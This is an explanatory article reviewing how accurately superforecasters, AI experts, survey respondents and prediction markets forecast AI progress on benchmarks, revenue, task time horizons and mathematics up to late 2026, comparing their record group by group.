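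The XPT gave its 169 participants much more time and help. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged the groups, and participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

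The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written explanations. Questions about the distant future couldn't be settled in time to pay anyone, so for those the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes these incentives and notes that superforecasters had not previously forecast AI timelines with money at stake.

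The first three rows of the table are benchmarks. QuALITY, which was not in the Hypermind contest, tests reading comprehension on long passages. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the results AI achieved, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
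| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

With a threshold of 10%, the superforecasters missed on three of the four questions and the experts missed only on the Olympiad. But the averages look worse than they are. Participants were forecasting a score or a year, so each percentage is most naturally read as the chance they gave to a result at least as high, or at least as early, as the real one. Read that way, even a perfectly calibrated group would average only 50%, since half of all results should fall above the middle of its forecasts and half below. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was close to that average.

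The superforecasters gave the four results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. If the results were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. If a single cause moved all four together, those chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are somewhere in between, because the same advances in language models contributed to all four results. The superforecasters were very probably too pessimistic about AI progress. The experts may have been too, but bad luck could explain much of their record.

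The superforecasters' first answers had been even lower. Around July 2022, they put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the same time. Steinhardt suspects that many of them had not heard of Minerva, while the AI experts had. By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but the revised forecasts still turned out too low.

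The experts' final median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but he left more room for a higher score. His 95th percentile was 97.5%, while theirs was 95%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed 95%, but only a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%. Steinhardt attributes the difference between his forecast and the experts' to practice, because novices tend to make their intervals too narrow.

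The Olympiad was the largest miss for both groups. Metaculus forecasters, who had the best record on benchmarks, were also late. After Minerva, they saw that AI was getting better at mathematics and moved their expected date for a gold medal from ten years away to seven, or around 2029. The medal came four years before that.

### The XPT forecasts that are still open

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament, and the disagreement was larger on questions about the more distant future. The superforecasters' median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists was 1%, and the AI experts' was 9%. For 2050, the figures were 20.5% and 46%. Both groups also forecast when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming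 problems of the kind used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Superforecasters expected it in 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and AI experts expected it in 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100.

Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom and nine answered the one about advanced AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters for each. The median of five answers is the third-highest, so the median expert forecast on AGI could have changed noticeably if one or two other people had taken part.

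Agreement within a group did not indicate accuracy either. Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers tripled. But on the AI questions that have resolved, the superforecasters were further from the truth than the AI experts.

Both groups also expected far less spending on AI than Planned Obsolescence did. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, while the blog's 2023 post predicted that one would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. (Participants rarely persuaded each other on the tournament's main questions.)

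Hadshar points to signs that many participants had no settled view about the long run. In a survey after the tournament, 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072). The median superforecaster also gave a 3.8% chance to the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only 3% to the same thing by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of these people must have contradicted themselves. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, and participants may have put less effort into it. Still, the organisers selected these people for their skill with probabilities, and researchers answering the ESPAI made a similar mistake about tasks and occupations.

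### Accuracy across all 38 questions

Over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, although the AI results alone favor the experts. The institute compared several groups of participants, and the best and worst differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, even though it scored the experts only on questions in their own field.

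Experts and superforecasters could be equally accurate overall and still differ clearly on AI, because the four questions in the table are a small part of the set. Experts generally expected more change than superforecasters did. This made their forecasts better on AI, where change was fast, but worse on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress and experts did so by more. The experts' better AI forecasts may owe as much to a general expectation of rapid change as to any knowledge of AI. Separating the two explanations would require AI questions on which progress was slow, but progress was fast on all four resolved questions.

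An educated member of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about level with the bottom 3% of the tournament. However, individual participants, who put in dozens of hours, did not beat two simple formulas that require no knowledge of the subject. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend.

The mix of questions explains part of this embarrassing result. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasting no change works very well on such questions, but it would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. An average score over the whole set therefore mostly rewards forecasters for not expecting anything dramatic, the opposite of what they needed to do on AI.

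The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" formula, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median removes errors that differ from person to person, such as a misread question or a careless guess, but not errors that nearly everyone shares. Almost all the superforecasters, for example, seem to have thought an early Olympiad gold very unlikely.

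The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show how seriously to take people's worries about human extinction in the coming century. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. With so few AI questions in the set, this is a weak test of whether people who understood AI progress were more worried about it. Still, neither side in the argument over AI risk can cite its overall score in the tournament as support.

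### The Metaculus tournaments

Questions that cover more than test scores give a less one-sided picture. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a series of AI questions for a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 that had resolved by 2023, 23 were yes-or-no questions and 11 were numeric. Overall, the forecasts did not lean towards either fast or slow progress.

In July 2021, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* reviewed 64 questions and found that forecasters on the main site had been too confident and had been surprised in both directions. It found weak evidence that they had expected more progress than occurred, the opposite of the later surprises. A discussion in *Personal forecasting retrospective* cites this finding as a reason not to revise one's views too strongly after the misses on MATH and MMLU. That was a fair reading of the evidence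 at the time, since two benchmarks are a small sample compared with 64 questions, but anyone who followed the advice would have been less prepared for the faster progress that followed.

The largest of these tournaments began with a set of questions that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved, and an analyst at Open Philanthropy (2023) scored them. Overall, the forecasts were not biased high or low, and actual results were spread evenly across the forecast distributions. Within categories, however, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but the error was small enough to be chance.

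The analyst gives three reasons to doubt one possible reading of the results, that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, too early to show much of their economic effect.

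On average, the tournament's forecasts were better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but they scored lower than Metaculus's numerical forecasts overall. Metaculus's log score for numerical questions measures improvement over that equal-likelihood baseline, with zero meaning no improvement. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 1.77 for the numerical questions in the 2019–2020 series and 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero.

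A Metaculus employee objected to both comparisons. Even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice will beat a forecast that gives every sum the same probability on only two rolls in three, so 70% is better than it sounds. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before the answer was known, whereas forecasters on other questions could usually keep updating until much closer to that time. The second objection is only partly convincing, because forecasts within the tournament that closed longer before the answer was known did not score noticeably worse.

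A similar dispute arose over yes-or-no questions in March 2023, when a critic calculated that Metaculus's AI forecasts were close to chance. Metaculus responded with a review of all 152 of its resolved AI questions. It rejected the claim that the forecasts' Brier score of 0.207 was equivalent to forecasting 50% on every question, which would score 0.25. The company was right that its forecasters did better than chance, but it also acknowledged that they did worse on AI than on the site's other subjects.

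The analyst at Open Philanthropy looked for a common cause behind the tournament's largest misses but found none. The misses included computing power, economic measures, and benchmarks for both text and images. None was a close call like the one over Minerva, where publication a day later would have changed the answer. When forecasters expected too much, they tended to be badly wrong. The true value was then more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

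## Have forecasts made since 2025 been more accurate?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have improved, at least among people who expected rapid progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, and their median forecasts for two of five benchmarks at the end of that year were almost exact. But they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached. A panel of experts that began work later in 2025 has a weaker record, and AI had passed some of its forecasts for the end of 2026 well before that date.

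### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest found most of its forecasters through its monthly newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, whereas the researchers in the 2023 ESPAI had given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are unusual even among AI researchers, so good forecasts from this group would not mean that the field as a whole had improved.

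The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025. Where it gives two starting values, the second includes o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out while the survey was open. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
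| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Low | 60% chance of "medium" | Yes |
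| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance of "high" | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy risk level | Low | 65% chance of "medium" | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | Medium | 40% chance of "high" | Void |

On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. The median respondent therefore expected AI to go from well below the expert standard to slightly above it within a year, and it did. The match may be less exact than it looks, because the final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Nobody had scored two strong rivals from Anthropic and OpenAI, and if either would have done better, the forecast was too low.

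The FrontierMath median was so close partly because errors cancelled out. The announcement of o3 in the middle of the survey moved the typical forecast from too low to too high. People who answered before it gave a median about 30% below the final score, while those who answered after it were about 10% too high. The Epoch AI writer also forecast too high a score. In May 2025 he expected it to be clearly above 50% by December, and he now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

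Forecasters did worst on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents said the tasks were hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny. By contrast, companies like to advertise their results on SWE-bench Verified, and respondents predicted scores that were too high. The many models Epoch AI has run on that benchmark have together solved 87% of the problems, but the best single model scored 80.9%.

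The OSWorld forecast was 13 points too low, although Epoch AI called it fairly close when the best known score was still 66.3%. Respondents who expected slow progress often thought the tasks required a model to interpret screenshots, but a model can do many of them without using the graphical interface. The benchmark's maintainers also replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so anyone who had studied the old version was forecasting a somewhat different test.

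### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue, but the part for OpenAI dated from August 2024. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion. The old starting figure explains roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold, while most people who explained their forecast seemed to expect two- or threefold growth.

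Some respondents, though probably few, may also have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for 2025, which would be lower for a growing company. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to full-year revenue. The other 22 were too vague to tell.

People who expected AI to change the world within a decade underestimated AI revenue and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of real-world effects are worse partly because good data to extrapolate from is scarcer. The revenue question fits this explanation, since even the organisers lacked an up-to-date figure.

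### OpenAI's risk levels

The company's framework rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, which voided the question about it. The risk level rose in the other three areas. The median forecasts for those three have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. None of the outcomes counts as a miss, since the lowest of these forecasts was 30%.

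That lowest forecast concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model could reach the "high" level by helping an expert develop a novel threat, or by meaningfully helping anyone with basic training create a threat. Many respondents doubted that a model could help an expert in this way, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also underestimated how soon a model would meaningfully help people with basic training, which GPT-5.2 appears to have done by the end of the year. OpenAI rates its own models, so respondents also had to predict how willing the company would be to report a risk, and some expected it to be more reluctant than it was.

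### Were the intervals wide enough?

Participants could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and about a third of them did. Across the seven numerical questions, 702 of the 906 intervals (77%) contained the true value. This is close to the 80% expected with good calibration, and much better than the Hypermind forecasters did in their first year. The share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. But the 906 intervals are much weaker evidence than 906 independent ones would be, because one surprising outcome makes many people's intervals wrong at once.

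Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but those who expected it later were slightly more accurate on the five benchmarks. Epoch AI found that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are a poor guide to when machines will replace workers.

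The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, asking about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and other subjects, as described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those forecasts are for 31 December 2026, so they have no final score yet.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations, chosen as the sort of people a government would consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. New surveys, called waves, come out every month for at least three years, and the institute repeats some questions to see whether the same people change their minds.

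Each question has a rule for settling it and shows past values where they exist. For quantities, participants give a median and quartiles, and the institute ties part of their pay to a proper scoring rule. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. These are better conditions for careful forecasting than the ESPAI offered, although only about 7% of the experts on the institute's lists had completed a survey by the time of the paper. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to match the lists and report that this leaves the main results unchanged. Reweighting can correct for things like a person's field, but not for a difference in outlook between people who join a forecasting panel and those who ignore the invitation. (The institute has also had to correct its account of one early question, for reasons set out in *Explaining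 a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.)

Of the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts, 51% came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. So even when the median forecast turns out far too low, a substantial group of experts may have been nearly right.

### The coding forecast

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. The best score counts even if later models do worse on newer problems, so the 2026 result cannot be lower than the level experts had expected for 2030. Todd gives a higher score, 53%,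 for the end of 2025.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the jump looked bigger than it was. The set had only 15 hard problems. When the panel answered, the four leading models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than those four combined.

Out of 15 problems, the median expert expected the record to rise from one solved to about two in 2026 and five by 2030. With so few problems, luck matters a lot. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more out of 15 about once in 20 tries, and companies release many models, of which only the luckiest or best sets the record. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI became five times better at programming in a month. It is a weaker defense of the forecast, because the question was about the record, and forecasters could have allowed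 for luck. Luck is also a poor explanation for a score of 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15.

Not everyone on the panel was so cautious. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### Use, revenue and regulation

One apparent underestimate, in LEAP's questions about AI use, has a different cause, which is that the survey gave participants a starting value that now looks too low. Todd reports that most participants expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. The survey had given them a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the research behind that number implied about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series as the 4.1%, AI-assisted work grew by about 40%, less than the doubling participants had expected.

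Forecasters underestimated company revenue for the second year running, and the same excuse does not apply here. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030, and that the median expert gave 25% by 2028. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both, so the order did not meet the forecast's criteria and the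 forecast remains open. Still, a government had restricted access to a leading model years before the panel's median date for the narrower event.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can do. It records how long each task takes a skilled human, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is always shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

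When LEAP asked about the 80% horizon on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

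Those forecasts implied rapid growth through the end of 2026, because going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by then requires the horizon to double about every seven months. The same panel expected much slower growth afterwards. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by the end of 2030, which would require the horizon to double only about once every three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling about every 20 months, and the public expected it by 2037.

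These are medians of separate questions, so it's possible that no participant held both views. Still, the panel seems to have expected a sharp slowdown, although there was no sign of one in the record. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it will pass eight hours in early 2027. By October 2026, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year, with a range of about five to nine, was on track.

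People who follow these measurements closely have also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, predicted early in 2026 that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the longest so far was about five hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explained that the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She had added a few hours because the recent trend might be faster.

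A few hours was a small allowance for that possibility. Starting from five hours, a doubling every six months gives 20 hours after a year, but one every four months gives 40 and one every three months gives 80. Most of the uncertainty in such a forecast therefore comes from the doubling time. By early 2026, progress had also surprised the AI Futures Project's members, even though they are known for expecting it to be rapid. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they write that AI's ability to carry out long coding tasks had grown faster than they expected over the previous three to five months, and that new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

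Some forecasters did assign most of their probability to the faster trend. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from the 2026 AI Digest survey. At one point, its prices implied a 53% chance of a doubling time under four months and about an 11% chance of one longer than six months, as in 2019–2025.

### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute found one of the clearest underestimates in a separate study of biological risks, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Among other things, they predicted when a language model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems.

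Both groups expected models to reach this and similar thresholds around 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test. This counts as an implausible outcome because the groups expected it in about five years and it happened in less than one.

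The specialists' knowledge of virology evidently did not help them much in predicting the date. They knew how hard the problems were for people, but the forecast also depended on how quickly language models were improving, which both they and the generalists misjudged. Epoch AI sees the same error in the AI Digest respondents' low forecast for OpenAI's weapons risk level. The two outcomes are related but different, since a model can match experts on a test without helping an amateur much in a laboratory.

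### How the panel revised its views

In LEAP's first wave, the institute asked participants how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. When the institute asked again nine months later, the averages had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, among the 264 people in those two groups who answered both times. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

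These changes are modest for a period in which AI progress outpaced several of the panel's forecasts. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. But the superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts. The level they most often considered most likely rose from "technology of the decade" at first to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

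Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. LEAP defines AGI as a system that can outperform a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. In the XPT four years earlier, superforecasters had put "advanced AI" 14 years later than the AI experts did. The gaps are not strictly comparable, because the definitions differ and LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers. But the superforecasters' earlier date for the eight-hour time horizon suggests that the change is real.

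### Which group did best?

Todd compared the groups' forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

The LEAP results support his view of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. For example, the public's median forecast for the share of work AI would assist with by 2030 was 10%, compared with 18% for experts. There is much less evidence for ranking superforecasters below experts. The two groups largely agreed in LEAP's first three waves, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress, and by the eighth wave superforecasters gave higher forecasts for time horizons than experts did. The best evidence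 that experts are ahead is still the XPT, which has only four resolved AI questions.

His comparison is also biased towards finding that forecasts were too low, because those errors can show up before the deadline. Many of the questions concern the end of 2026, and he was writing in October. If AI had already passed a forecast for December, that forecast was clearly too low, but one that AI had not yet reached could still come true. The same problem affects the longer-term questions, since a model can pass a 2030 forecast in 2026, but no one can confirm that the forecast was too high until 2030.

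Accuracy also depends on the subject. Todd relies heavily on benchmarks, time horizons, mathematics and revenue, where progress has been fast. He notes, however, that most forecasters, including himself, were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. LEAP has also asked about driverless taxis, electricity use, new drugs, AI companionship and the hiring of junior staff. Most of these forecasts are for 2030 or later, and the cautious groups may prove accurate on some of them.

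Todd's own forecasts are one example of how quickly a person can adjust. He joined LEAP in August 2025, and by his count three of his forecasts fell within his stated interval and two missed, both because they were much too slow. By the end of that year he was giving more weight to the faster trend, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. The only one he now thinks may be too high is his forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading companies by the end of 2026.

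## Why did AI's results in mathematics surprise almost everyone?

In early 2022, OpenAI announced a program that had solved two problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had solved two Millennium Prize problems, one of them in partnership with a mathematician, and hundreds of less famous open problems. Almost every recorded forecast had put such results years or decades later. Many forecasters expected a long wait between AI winning a contest for teenagers and AI solving problems that professionals had failed to solve, but it took only 14 months.

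### The disagreement over an Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both study the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would soon have an answer, and chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

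Christiano gave AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He thought a gold medal was more likely, because a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and the problems might suit a machine in one of the four years. He thought AI could already solve most geometry problems and many inequalities.

A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest replied that winning the medal and solving the hardest problem differed more in difficulty than that. On the 2015 problems, the commenter said, a program might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth. Much the same happened in 2025, when the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each won with 35 points and failed only on problem six. Christiano was therefore right about that year's hardest problem but wrong about the medal.

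The two men had agreed on how to score their forecasts. Yudkowsky gave the event twice Christiano's probability, so he stood to gain one bit on the log score if it happened and lose about an eighth of a bit if it didn't. A reader who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Another commenter called that change far too large, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that a much smaller one would be reasonable. He had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

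Other people were already more optimistic than either Yudkowsky or Christiano. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. The market that grew out of the exchange, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 58% early on, until a trader bet it down to 40%. A forecast of 40% scores 1.3 bits (lower is better), compared with 2.6 for Yudkowsky's 16% and 3.6 for Christiano's 8%, so Yudkowsky won the disagreement with a much worse forecast than the market's. A few months later, the domain experts in the XPT gave almost exactly the same probability as Christiano, and the superforecasters went far below it.

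### What people expected for unsolved problems

AI researchers expected AI to take far longer to solve open mathematical problems than Olympiad problems, whose answers are already known. In the 2023 ESPAI, as Grace and colleagues report, each of the 39 tasks received about 250 estimates. Solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, came last at 27 years away, and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was second to last at 22 years. Respondents expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house, which requires a capable robot, ten years before it solved a Millennium problem. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the expected date for a Millennium problem had moved later, to about 2054.

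The LEAP panel was much less pessimistic in 2025. Its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports the 20% figure, which does not count as a miss under the 10% rule. The panel gave no separate number for 2026. Murphy and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter giving less than 30%.

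Part of that disagreement was over a remark from January 2025, when the chief executive of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. He turned out to mean the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP participants with high forecasts often cited the remark in their explanations, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company solved the problem 20 months after he spoke.

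The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers, were also too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. Todd reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

Todd estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved problem by the end of 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He explains that he did not expect AI to run out of FrontierMath problems so soon, and that he thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights.

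In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters on the platforms were usually closer than the surveyed researchers. In November 2025, 230 Metaculus users put a 38% chance on AI solving the next Millennium problem, according to isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). On a related question, 61 users expected somebody to solve one by September 2031. Their interquartile range ran from October 2028, which was already two years too late, to February 2036.

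Traders on Manifold changed their minds faster. In December 2025, the price in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* implied a 13% chance of success before 2027. By April 2026, that price had risen to 29%, and the price for the following year had risen to 42%.

Low forecasts were sometimes right. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that an AI system would solve one by the end of June 2025, and none did. Anyone who had bet against AI solving a famous problem would have won every year until 2026. That record may have made the low forecasts look better founded than they were.

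Some mathematicians planned for the possibility of rapid change. In his spare time, van Doorn works on problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 he considered himself better at mathematics than AI, but he did not know how long that would last, so he hurried to finish the projects he wanted to be his own (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### September to November 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, its core shrinking and spinning faster, until the flow reaches a singularity, where it stops being smooth.

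OpenAI had begun only a week earlier. After hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained, running about 100 copies at first and later as many as 10,000. The copies exchanged messages and reached the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

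The company also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof AI had found so far, by a significant margin. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on closely related problems, compared the moment to Garry Kasparov's contest with the chess computer Deep Blue, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *After Math* (2026).

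Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Each solved a well-known and important open problem, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). One of them concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how much the number of primes up to n can differ from a simple estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is never much more than the square root of n.

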